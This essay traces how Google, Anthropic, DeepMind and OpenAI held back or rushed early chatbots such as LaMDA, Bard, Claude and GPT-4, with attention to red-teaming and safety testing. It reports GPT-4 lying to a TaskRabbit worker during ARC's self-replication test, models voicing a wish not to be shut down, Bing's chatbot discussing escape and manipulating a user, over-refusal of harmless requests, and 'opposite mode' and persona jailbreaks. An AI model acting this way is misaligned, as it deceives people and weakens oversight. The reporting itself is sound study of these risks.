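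Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022, but dropped the idea when his conclusion that the model was sentient began to cause controversy inside the company. He is the only named source for this account. If it is right, Google was considering a chatbot release six months before OpenAI launched one. Google fired Lemoine later that year, after he published his claim and his conversations with LaMDA. It said that his concerns lacked merit and that he had violated its data-security policies.

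While Google executives were citing fairness as a reason to hold back a chatbot, the company was losing people it had hired to study fairness. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, both left against their will between December 2020 and February 2021, in a dispute that involved a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. Gebru said Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Given this dispute, the decision to hold back the chatbot can't be explained simply by the influence of Google's ethics staff.

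### AI Test Kitchen

Google opened LaMDA to outsiders cautiously in 2022. In his conference speech that May, Pichai (2022) announced LaMDA 2 and an app called AI Test Kitchen. He said that testing by thousands of employees had reduced the model's inaccurate or offensive replies, but that it might still produce some. Ghahramani (2022) wrote in *Understanding the world through language* that Google would open the app "to small groups of people gradually". From 25 August, people in the US could ask for access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022).

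The LaMDA app restricted what users could talk about. Google (2022) described three demos in a post opening the app to New Zealanders. In the first, the user named a place and LaMDA helped them imagine it. In the second, LaMDA broke a goal into smaller tasks. The third was a conversation about dogs, and LaMDA tried to return to dogs if the user changed the subject. Users could mark a reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue.

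Before the launch, Google's red team found that LaMDA still stereotyped people by gender and cultural background, and sometimes failed to answer harmless messages because it could not tell them from hostile ones. Google added filters for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content, which it said had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Google had also concluded that outside feedback was now the most useful way to improve the model.

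The trial's design limited the feedback. Deborah Raji, a researcher who specialises in auditing AI systems, argued that Google's control over the prompts would give outsiders a skewed picture of the system, Quartz reported. That seems right, because a conversation that has to stay on dogs is a good test of whether a model can keep to a subject, but it shows little about what will happen when people ask for medical advice or help with homework.

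### ChatGPT and the "code red"

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. At a staff meeting in December, Google employees asked whether their company had missed an opportunity. Dean answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was therefore moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to CNBC's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*.

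Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reported that Pichai and Dean worried that a bad chatbot would make people trust Google's other products less. Dean said he wanted to put language models into prominent products, and that until then Google had mostly used them "under the covers". According to 9to5Google (2022), he also acknowledged that ChatGPT met a real need.

Google was already changing course privately. That month its leaders declared a "code red". Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reported that they also asked the founders, who had stepped back in 2019, to help with strategy.

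A Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), gives the most detailed account of how this affected safety reviews. It drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. Google scored products in several categories to decide whether to release them. In December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the team responsible for upholding the AI Principles that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need 100% for child safety, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, where staff might previously have aimed for 99%. Employees also said managers had told ethics staff not to obstruct the new AI products.

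Google announced Bard, a chatbot partly based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard made a factual error in its first public demonstration, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Some employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched", and Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Bard had not been ready to be a product. Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours testing Bard.

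According to Bloomberg, one tester called Bard "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on scuba diving could easily have killed someone. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard could cause harm and was not ready. People familiar with the matter said that Gennai overruled it. Gennai gave a different account, saying that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with better safeguards and disclaimers.

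Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list in March 2023 and called it an experiment. That was about 22 months after it announced LaMDA and less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

Google lowered its standard for release because a competitor had launched first. It told the Journal that it often reconsidered its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard "even if it wasn't perfect". Google said that responsible AI was still a top priority, and some employees told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than its competitors. LaMDA had improved over the years, but nothing in the public record suggests that it became safe enough between December and March.

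### What the delay gained and what it cost

Google spent some of the time fine-tuning the model, which improved it, and employees found faults that Google could fix before outsiders saw them. Google also avoided a scandal like Tay's. Its fears were reasonable. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users reported disturbing conversations within days, and the company had to limit the length of chats.

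It is harder to argue that the public gained much from the wait. Google published research on the risks, but outsiders could not test the model, and the company seems to have dropped some of its caution just as it was about to reach a large audience. If a company abandons a standard as soon as a rival launches, the standard protects the public only until then. Google had few rivals in 2022. Anthropic was also holding back a chatbot, and OpenAI had not yet released one.

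The harm to Google is clearer. OpenAI got the credit for a kind of product that Google had built first, along with feedback from millions of users. Google also lost De Freitas and Shazeer, the two people who had pushed hardest for a launch. Pichai personally asked them to stay but would not promise to release LaMDA, and they left in late 2021 to found Character.AI. Shazeer later said, "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup."

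### Character.AI and the lawsuits

Character.AI released its chatbot in 2022. Users could talk to invented characters or imitations of famous people, such as Socrates, and create their own. In August 2024 Google paid for a licence to the company's technology and rehired both founders, along with some of their colleagues. The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal cost $2.7 billion. Part of that money bought out Character.AI's investors. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, the family of models that had replaced LaMDA.

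Two months later, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. She argued that the product was dangerous by design and that Google shared responsibility because the founders had developed the underlying technology there. Google said it was separate from Character.AI and had played no part in designing or running the app. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including those against Google.

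Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar cases. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with the families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm or whether Google was liable.

The lawsuits support Google's general point that an impressive prototype may not be safe for everyday public use, but they fit its specific worries less well. Google had cited bias, offensive replies and falsehoods as reasons for holding back Meena and LaMDA. The families' main complaint was that teenagers had become emotionally dependent on characters that seemed to care about them.

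Thoppilan and colleagues at Google warned that people might treat a chatbot as if it had a personality, and admitted that their safety measure could not capture harms that develop slowly, such as "developing a dependency relation". The measure judged one reply at a time, so a chatbot could pass on every reply and still be bad for a lonely 14-year-old who talked to it for hours each day. Even if LaMDA had met Google's standard, the company would not have known whether it was safe in this respect.

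Character.AI also built its product around role-play and let teenagers use it, which Google might not have done, whereas De Freitas and Shazeer had wanted to put LaMDA into an assistant that mostly answered practical questions. That difference may have mattered less than it seems, since in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old brought a similar case against OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general assistant.

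### Did Google wait too long?

Google's leaders have since given different accounts of the delay. In February 2023 Pichai reminded employees that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market and had earned people's trust over time. In October 2025 he said publicly that Google's chatbot still had too many problems to release when ChatGPT appeared, and that Google would probably have launched one a few months later anyway.

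Sergey Brin was harsher when he spoke at Stanford that December. He said Google had made a mistake by investing too little in the technology after inventing the Transformer, and had been too scared to release a chatbot because chatbots say stupid things.

Pichai's version is plausible, since Google was already widening access to LaMDA in autumn 2022. But the AI Test Kitchen was much more restricted than an open chatbot, and Pichai and Dean were still arguing for patience at the December staff meeting. Brin's explanation fits the earlier refusals better. Google could have let a few universities study Meena in 2020, as OpenAI had with GPT-2, with little risk to its search business.

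## The first Claude, held back in 2022

Anthropic also held back a chatbot while Google was turning down its engineers' requests to release LaMDA. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, had left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. By the summer of 2022, it had about 50 employees and an assistant called Claude, which it did not launch until March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

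Anthropic explained this decision in *Core views on AI safety*, which it published on 8 March 2023, six days before the launch. The essay sets out why the company expected rapid AI progress, what dangers it saw, and how it approached safety research. Anthropic justified building powerful models despite its worries about AI by arguing that some safety methods only work on large models, and that the worst problems may only appear in systems close to human ability. But building such models to study them could also hasten the arrival of dangerous ones.

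The essay discusses Claude in two sentences of a passage about research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish such research, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It had kept the spring 2022 model for safety research, and was now releasing Claude because the best public models had come closer to Claude's capabilities.

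In that passage, Anthropic claimed only that releasing Claude would no longer show the world much that was new, not that Claude had become safe enough to release.

### When was Claude ready?

Accounts of the timing differ. In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for Time, Perrigo wrote that the company had just finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT. In an early 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months. Counting from spring 2022 gives a delay of 9 to 12 months.

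These accounts are consistent if the main training run ended in spring and Anthropic had a usable chatbot by about the end of the summer, since six months before the launch was mid-September. In that case, the first few months after training were ordinary development, and Anthropic chose to hold the model back for the six months Amodei described. Anthropic has not published the dates that would confirm this.

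### The reasons Anthropic has given since

Amodei usually explains that he did not want to start a race. In a February 2026 podcast, transcribed in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), he said Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build these systems safely. He also gave the Council on Foreign Relations a second reason: the technology was so new that Anthropic was unsure of its safety properties.

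Other accounts emphasize different reasons. In *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*, Roose (2023) wrote after several weeks inside the company that employees had feared people would misuse the model. According to Summify's summary of an August 2025 interview with Tom Brown, another co-founder, Anthropic had a version of Claude running in the messaging service Slack by mid-2022. The company held it back partly because it was unsure how the release would affect society and partly because it had not built enough infrastructure to serve the public. Brown also recalled, in InfoCaptor's transcript of the interview, *Anthropic Co-founder*, that the founders had not known at the start whether they would make a product.

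These reasons could all be true, but they predict different behaviour. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 did not make Claude harder to misuse, so it gave a company worried mainly about misuse no new reason to launch. It did give one to a company that had feared starting a race, because the race had now started, and to a company that had been unsure whether anyone wanted the product. Anthropic's decision to launch that winter therefore fits the racing explanation better than the misuse one, but it also fits the less flattering explanation that Anthropic had been a research group and not yet a business.

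Every public explanation also came after ChatGPT's success. An internal memo from the summer of 2022 would be much better evidence than anything Amodei has said since, but Anthropic has not published one.

### How a release could start a race

The argument for holding back has several steps:

1. In 2022 a few laboratories knew how capable the newest language models were. Most investors, executives and politicians did not.
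2. A chatbot that anyone can try would teach them this far more effectively than a research paper.
3. Money would then flow into the field, and rivals would feel pressure to release their own products quickly, with less testing.
4. More money and more competitors would bring more powerful models sooner, and safety research might not speed up by as much.
5. So each month without such a product is an extra month to prepare.

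Amodei called the situation in 2022 a "one-time overhang". The models could do much more than the public knew, and the first impressive product would close that gap. He thought that once someone else had released such a product, holding back a model of the same quality would gain nothing, so Anthropic was free to release Claude.

The fourth step is the weakest. Perrigo noted that ChatGPT also alerted regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, so publicity speeds up some of the preparation too. And if, as Anthropic believes, the most important safety work needs models near human level, then a delay that pushes back every later model by three months adds three months of work on weak models but no time with strong ones.

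Restraint also works only if nearly every lab practices it. Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a selfish reason not to. By the autumn of 2022, at least Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had chatbots the public could not freely use, and any one of them could end the wait by releasing its own. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the company's essay, Matuschak objected that the essay did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or the strong incentives everyone involved would have to go faster.

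### The rumours that reached OpenAI

The race that Amodei had feared began within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, with Google declaring a "code red" in December. Anthropic may have helped start the race even though it had not released anything.

In June 2026 Reuters reported, in an article reprinted by Inside Retail and based on four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had been working on a chat assistant and at one point considered launching it alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as fast as possible. One of the four people recalled that staff suddenly had two weeks to ship it.

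If this is right, Claude influenced Anthropic's most important competitor even while it was withheld from the public, because Altman only needed to believe that Anthropic might launch first. ChatGPT came out 104 days before GPT-4, so the rumours may have started the race about three and a half months earlier.

The sources are anonymous, though, and OpenAI had considered March 2023 without settling on it. OpenAI's managers were also less decided than the story of a two-week rush suggests. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*, Lightcap recalled that executives spent a whole meeting in the weeks before the launch debating whether to release ChatGPT at all. Without a rival to worry about, they might have waited much longer than March.

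### A few months, or only a different leader?

Amodei said in 2026 that "the world probably gained a few months" from Anthropic's restraint. But the restraint may have hardly delayed the race and only let OpenAI lead it. Which view is right depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had tried to launch in 2022.

By Amodei's logic, Anthropic's main reason for waiting was gone once ChatGPT came out on 30 November, yet it took another 104 days to release Claude. Preparing a launch might have taken just as long a few months earlier. If so, starting at the beginning of June would have meant releasing Claude in mid-September, 11 weeks before ChatGPT. Starting at the beginning of September would have meant releasing it in mid-December, two weeks after ChatGPT, and holding it back would have gained nothing.

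This estimate may be too harsh. Anthropic had little reason to hurry once OpenAI had gone first, and OpenAI turned its existing work into a product in about two weeks. Still, the estimate suggests that "a few months" is near the top of the plausible range.

An early Claude also might not have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT. Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reported that this was one reason some OpenAI employees doubted ChatGPT would succeed. To start a race, a public chatbot had to be good and available to enough people. A 50-person company with little serving capacity might have had to release Claude through a waiting list, with much less effect.

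Three kinds of evidence would help decide between the two readings. Anthropic's launch plans from 2022, if it made any, would show how soon it could have released Claude and to how many people. Testing the spring 2022 model against the original ChatGPT would show whether it was good enough to attract similar attention. OpenAI's records from that November would show whether it would have released ChatGPT without the rumours. If Claude was ready by midsummer and as good as ChatGPT, Amodei is probably right about the few months. If it was slow, rough or impossible to serve widely, Anthropic's decision to hold it back mostly changed which company released first.

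Even if withholding Claude gained a few months, it would not have delayed every later model equally. OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training run by the end of August 2022, so launching Claude in September could not have made that run happen sooner. A September launch could have hastened GPT-4's release and brought forward the investment that paid for later models.

Judging from the record, withholding Claude probably delayed the AI race by zero to three months.

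### What the restraint cost Anthropic

Amodei told the podcast that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Perrigo thought it had likely cost the company billions of dollars. According to Reuters, Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, until an update to its programming tool Claude Code put it ahead in late 2025.

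The lost consumer lead is hard to verify, for the same reason as the months gained. ChatGPT drew millions of users quickly, and Anthropic would have needed to serve about as many. The two claims also depend on each other. If Claude could have become what ChatGPT became, withholding it lost Anthropic a valuable lead and probably did delay the race. Otherwise, it had little effect on either.

Perrigo reported that the decision also won Anthropic trust among many people concerned about AI safety, who saw it as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money and gave Amodei's warnings more weight than similar ones from Altman. An October 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covered how companies and governments can make their intentions believable. It described "costly signals", which are statements or actions that persuade because the sender would lose something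 by going back on them. The report used the delay of Claude as an example and contrasted it with the launch of ChatGPT. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman complained to her about the comparison a few weeks before the board fired him.

But holding Claude back is good evidence of Amodei's sincerity only if he expected to give up a lot by doing so. In the summer of 2022 hardly anyone knew how valuable a chatbot would be, and some of the people building ChatGPT expected it to fail. Amodei may have thought he was giving up much less than he now believes he did. In 2024 he told Perrigo he suspected he had made the right choice, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

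Although Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, in March 2024 it released Claude 3, which Perrigo described as by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public.

### Research during the delay

The most concrete benefit of the delay was the safety research Anthropic published between spring 2022 and the launch. In August 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues described almost 39,000 attempts by paid testers to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models. Models trained on human feedback became harder to draw such answers from as they got larger, while the other types improved little with size. The researchers published the attempts so that others could study them.

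That December, Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI, a way to train a model with a written list of principles. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of which answer is less harmful. Anthropic used this method in the Claude it began selling in March 2023, so that product benefited from work done during the wait.

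The same month, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of questions for testing how such models behave. Larger models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, and more training on human feedback made models express a stronger wish not to be shut down. Anthropic had hoped to find problems like these by studying large models early.

It is less certain how much of this work used Claude itself. The research models in the papers had up to 52 billion parameters. The data company Scale AI reviewed Claude in January 2023 and reported that Anthropic had described it as newer and larger than the model in the Constitutional AI paper. The research and the product clearly shared methods, but not all the experiments in the papers were run on the withheld chatbot.

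The research also did not strictly require Anthropic to keep Claude private, since the company could have sold access and continued the same experiments. The stronger argument for holding it back is that a launch would have occupied a large share of the 50-person staff and moved some people from research to answering customers and fixing servers.

### Gopher, the model DeepMind never sold

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had already kept a language model called Gopher private for longer. It trained the 280-billion-parameter model in November and December 2020, and Jack Rae and colleagues described it in a paper in December 2021. Gopher beat the best published results from other language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison. DeepMind never sold it or opened it to the public.

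Some of that year went into analysis, since the paper was more than 100 pages long and came out alongside a separate study of the risks of language models. The paper caused nothing like the rush that followed ChatGPT, which supports the second step of Amodei's argument, that products persuade people in a way that papers don't.

Papers can still help competitors. In March 2022, DeepMind reported that its Chinchilla model outperformed Gopher with about the same amount of computing, using a quarter of the parameters but over four times as much training text. Any laboratory could use that finding to train a stronger model with the same amount of computing. DeepMind withheld Chinchilla but published the finding, which was the kind of research Anthropic preferred to keep to itself.

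## GPT-4 and seven months of private testing, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run in August 2022, a few months after Anthropic finished the first Claude. Both models came out on 14 March 2023. OpenAI published a much fuller account of its preparations than Google or Anthropic had, but it left out some of the most useful details.

### Six months or eight?

OpenAI has given two figures for the length of this work. In the system card at the back of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. In a separately published copy of the card, OpenAI gave six months, with a footnote that some safety work, such as tests on unfinished versions of the model, had started earlier. OpenAI edited the separate copy after the launch, since it mentions DALL-E 3, an image generator from late 2023. The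 lower figure may be a correction, but OpenAI has not explained the difference.

OpenAI began preparing GPT-4 for release in early August, a little over seven months before the launch, or eight months if every calendar month from August to March is counted. The six-month figure probably refers to post-training, since Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company had spent about six months after the main training run making GPT-4 safer and easier to use (Fortune, 2023).

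### What the outside experts tested

The experts OpenAI started recruiting in August tested a series of models. One was an early version that could follow instructions but had few safeguards, and others had some of the safeguards OpenAI was developing. The experts had months for repeated rounds of testing, far longer than OpenAI gave the testers of o3 two years later.

OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts skewed the results. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries and either advanced degrees or industry experience, so they were more likely to find the problems that academics and AI companies already worried about.

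Experts compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. In some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without reducing its accuracy. It could also suggest vulnerable targets and companies that were more likely to break US export rules. But the experts could not get it to design a new biochemical substance, and its longer answers contained more mistakes. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would mainly help people without scientific training, by gathering and explaining public information that was hard to find.

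Security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It could draft a convincing phishing email if given enough background on the target.

One tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a chemical supplier's catalogue, then used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The same steps could find substitutes for a dangerous compound. The tester ordered one of the suggested chemicals, and it arrived at their home even though the supplier had required a university address.

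To test whether GPT-4 could copy itself, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) put it in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether the program, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more and set up further copies. GPT-4 was ineffective at this. In one task, though, it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should invent an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

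ARC's result is only moderately reassuring, because ARC could not train GPT-4 further for these tasks and never tested the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do both before anyone could reliably judge the released model's abilities, but it launched GPT-4 without waiting. OpenAI dated its own adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March, four days before release, though it had tested similar versions earlier.

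### Teaching GPT-4 when to refuse

Contractors provided the human feedback for GPT-4's post-training by writing sample answers and ranking answers from the model. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-4 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

This made GPT-4 much safer but left gaps wherever OpenAI's instructions to the contractors had been vague. The model could still give advice on committing crimes, and it refused some harmless requests. OpenAI tried to fix both problems by having a copy of GPT-4 grade answers against written rules. The copy sorted each answer into a category, such as a plain refusal, an evasive refusal or an answer with forbidden content. During training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. It also used its models to rewrite forbidden requests as similar but acceptable ones,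 to check that GPT-4 did not refuse those.

In one test, an expert wrote the opening of a home recipe for a dangerous chemical, promising simple ingredients and plain language, and had GPT-4 continue it. The early version supplied the steps and a chemical scheme, which OpenAI redacted when it published the example. The launch version briefly refused. OpenAI had collected extra training data on requests like this after hearing from its experts, so the testing led to a fix in this case.

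OpenAI also corrected excessive caution, though the change was less dramatic. An early version of GPT-4 would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later one warned about the health risks and then suggested tobacco shops and duty-free sales.

OpenAI chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 improved. OpenAI also published failures of the launch version. Users could get forbidden content by asking GPT-4 to answer in an "opposite mode". They could also get it by giving the model an offensive persona in the system message, where developers set the model's role.

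Because training could not prevent all misuse, OpenAI also monitored how people used the model. Automated classifiers scanned for content that might break the company's rules, and human reviewers checked that the classifiers were working. OpenAI could warn, suspend or ban people who repeatedly asked for forbidden content.

### What the 82% figure leaves out

OpenAI measured its best-known safety results for GPT-4 against GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often, and it followed OpenAI's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often.

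OpenAI also described GPT-4 on its product page as 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual answers. In the technical report, it put the gain on its internal factuality tests at 19 percentage points. If both figures describe the same result, GPT-3.5 scored a little under half and GPT-4 about two thirds, so GPT-4 still failed about a third of a test that OpenAI had designed to be difficult.

Without the early GPT-4's score on the same tests, OpenAI's 82% figure can't show how much the later work achieved. If GPT-3.5 answered 50 out of 100 forbidden requests, GPT-4 at launch answered 9, or 82% fewer. The later work would then have stopped 61 answers if the early GPT-4 answered 70 of the requests, but only 21 if it answered 30.

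The 82% figure may understate what the later work achieved, since OpenAI found that the early GPT-4 increased risks in areas such as planning attacks. The 40% figure probably overstates it, since part of the gain in accuracy seemed to come from GPT-4's size and the amount of data in its main training run, as Jakub Pachocki, another OpenAI researcher, told Fortune. Both were already in place in August.

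OpenAI published one figure comparing GPT-4 with an earlier version. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, its work to reduce false answers raised accuracy from about 30% to about 60%. The earlier version seems to have been the base model or something close to it, so the gain includes the effect of post-training that any company would have done before selling GPT-4.

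Post-training also made the model's confidence much less reliable. The base model had been right about 80% of the time when it was 80% confident in an answer.

### The people who had GPT-4 early

Several companies and researchers used GPT-4 before the public could. Duolingo, Stripe and Khan Academy were working on adding it to their products, according to Winaero's *The Bing chatbot is actually based on the GPT-4 language model*. OpenAI wrote that its launch partners had found GPT-4 easier to build on than GPT-3.5.

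Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also had early access. The week after the launch, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described their experiments with an unreleased version. Three times over about a month, they had asked GPT-4 to write code that drew a unicorn, and the drawings became noticeably better. So OpenAI was still improving the model's abilities while it worked on safety.

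Microsoft also wanted GPT-4 for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before release. Microsoft later wrote that the two companies had established the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them or getting that board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in April 2026. OpenAI had advised against the test, Madhyamam reported in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* had reported much earlier on signs that Bing's chatbot was in use there by late November 2022 and already misbehaving.

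Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the trial. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article about a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the same winter Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Episodes like these contributed to the distrust that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023.

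Both accounts draw partly on people who had fallen out with Altman, but they agree about what happened in India. If they are right, the joint board could not stop a partner that already had the model from using it, and the people responsible for overseeing OpenAI did not know that the partner had done so.

### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that anyone could try a few queries and sign up for fuller access, and that Microsoft expected to reach millions of people within weeks. Microsoft did not say that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. Neowin noted that the company had mentioned only its own "Prometheus" model and an unnamed next-generation model from OpenAI. On 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's users had been using an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, as many people had assumed.

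If the Bing preview counts as public access, the delay was 160 to 190 days rather than 195 to 225. The preview had a sign-up list, so 14 March remains the better date for general release, though many people had already used GPT-4 by then.

Bing's chatbot was therefore using GPT-4 when it argued with people, discussed ways to escape its restrictions, and told a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage and run away with it. These disturbing conversations soon led Microsoft to limit the length of chats.

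OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft went ahead anyway. The Journal's sources were anonymous, and people at OpenAI obviously stood to benefit from this version of events once Bing had embarrassed Microsoft. Still, the warning is consistent with OpenAI's reported advice about India.

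Bing is the best available evidence of what GPT-4 was like with less preparation. Microsoft's version reached the public five weeks before OpenAI's and had conspicuous faults that OpenAI's mostly avoided. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft had customised the model for search and connected it to the web, which could have caused some of the faults. The faults were also mainly disturbing or embarrassing, and don't show that an earlier release would have helped anyone make a weapon, which was the sort of risk many of OpenAI's experts had been hired to study.

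### How much of the delay was voluntary?

Some readers of the system card suspected that OpenAI was presenting ordinary product development as a safety measure. Lowe's description of the six months partly supports this suspicion, as do GPT-4's gains in problem-solving and handling long texts, which customers would have wanted however safe the model was.

On the other hand, a company in a hurry to sell a chatbot could have skipped much of the work, including the consultations with nuclear weapons specialists, the outside test of self-replication and the study of international competition. OpenAI could also have run some of this testing alongside product work, in which case that testing added little to the delay.

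Microsoft's behaviour gives a rough idea of how soon a less cautious company would have released GPT-4. Microsoft opened Bing five weeks before OpenAI's launch, and the reported Indian trial was under way about three and a half months before the launch. This suggests that OpenAI chose to wait for between a sixth and a half of the seven months, and spent the rest on work that even a hasty company would have had to do.

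The upper figure is doubtful. A trial in one country doesn't prove that Microsoft could have launched worldwide in November, and the reported misbehaviour suggests that such a launch would have gone badly. The lower figure is more reliable, because Microsoft did offer the product to the public in February. GPT-4 also improved in ordinary ways during the extra weeks, so they shouldn't all be counted as a sacrifice for safety.

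### The forecasts about a race

OpenAI also worried that GPT-4 could push its competitors into a race that would lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring powerful AI sooner. In the system card, it called this "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for spending so long on GPT-4 before launch. Anthropic had held back Claude out of a similar fear.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the timing, publicity and method of selling GPT-4 would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months to release GPT-4 and announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. The OpenAI staff credited with this work included Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left the company and co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*.

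OpenAI did not take the first suggestion, a further six-month delay that would have moved the release to mid-September 2023. The company published the forecast alongside the model but did not explain why it decided against waiting.

OpenAI did respond to the second, writing that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity when a product has new abilities that anyone can easily try. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had introduced with little fanfare. That is a fair reason to expect less from a quiet launch, but OpenAI did not try very hard to launch GPT-4 quietly. It promoted the model with a teaser video in which two Microsoft executives briefly appeared, according to GeekWire.

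OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, design, training data and computing power secret, citing both competition and safety. This may have made the model harder to copy. But the secrecy also protected OpenAI's business, so it is weak evidence that the company had taken the forecasts seriously.

OpenAI published only the direction of the forecasts, so it is hard to say whether it should have followed the advice. Waiting six more months would not have been worth it to slow competitors by a week, but slowing them by several months would have been valuable. OpenAI called its methods experimental, so no single forecast should have been treated as decisive, but that is a weak reason for leaving out the numbers.

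OpenAI also looked at GPT-4's effect on international stability, which it expected to come mainly through greater demand for competing products in other countries. A quiet announcement would do little to reduce that demand once people were using GPT-4 and their governments or employers wanted an alternative.

### Why OpenAI released it in March

OpenAI described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, allowing useful applications and learning from public use. It acknowledged that many risks remained and did not publish a safety score that GPT-4 had to reach before release. The documents therefore don't show that the model met a safety standard in March that it had failed to meet in January.

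GPT-4's release date may have come from an older plan. According to the Reuters account of the rumours about Claude, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023 before ChatGPT existed. If that is right, OpenAI released GPT-4 roughly when it had expected to, and the success of ChatGPT and Google's "code red" brought the launch forward little, if at all.

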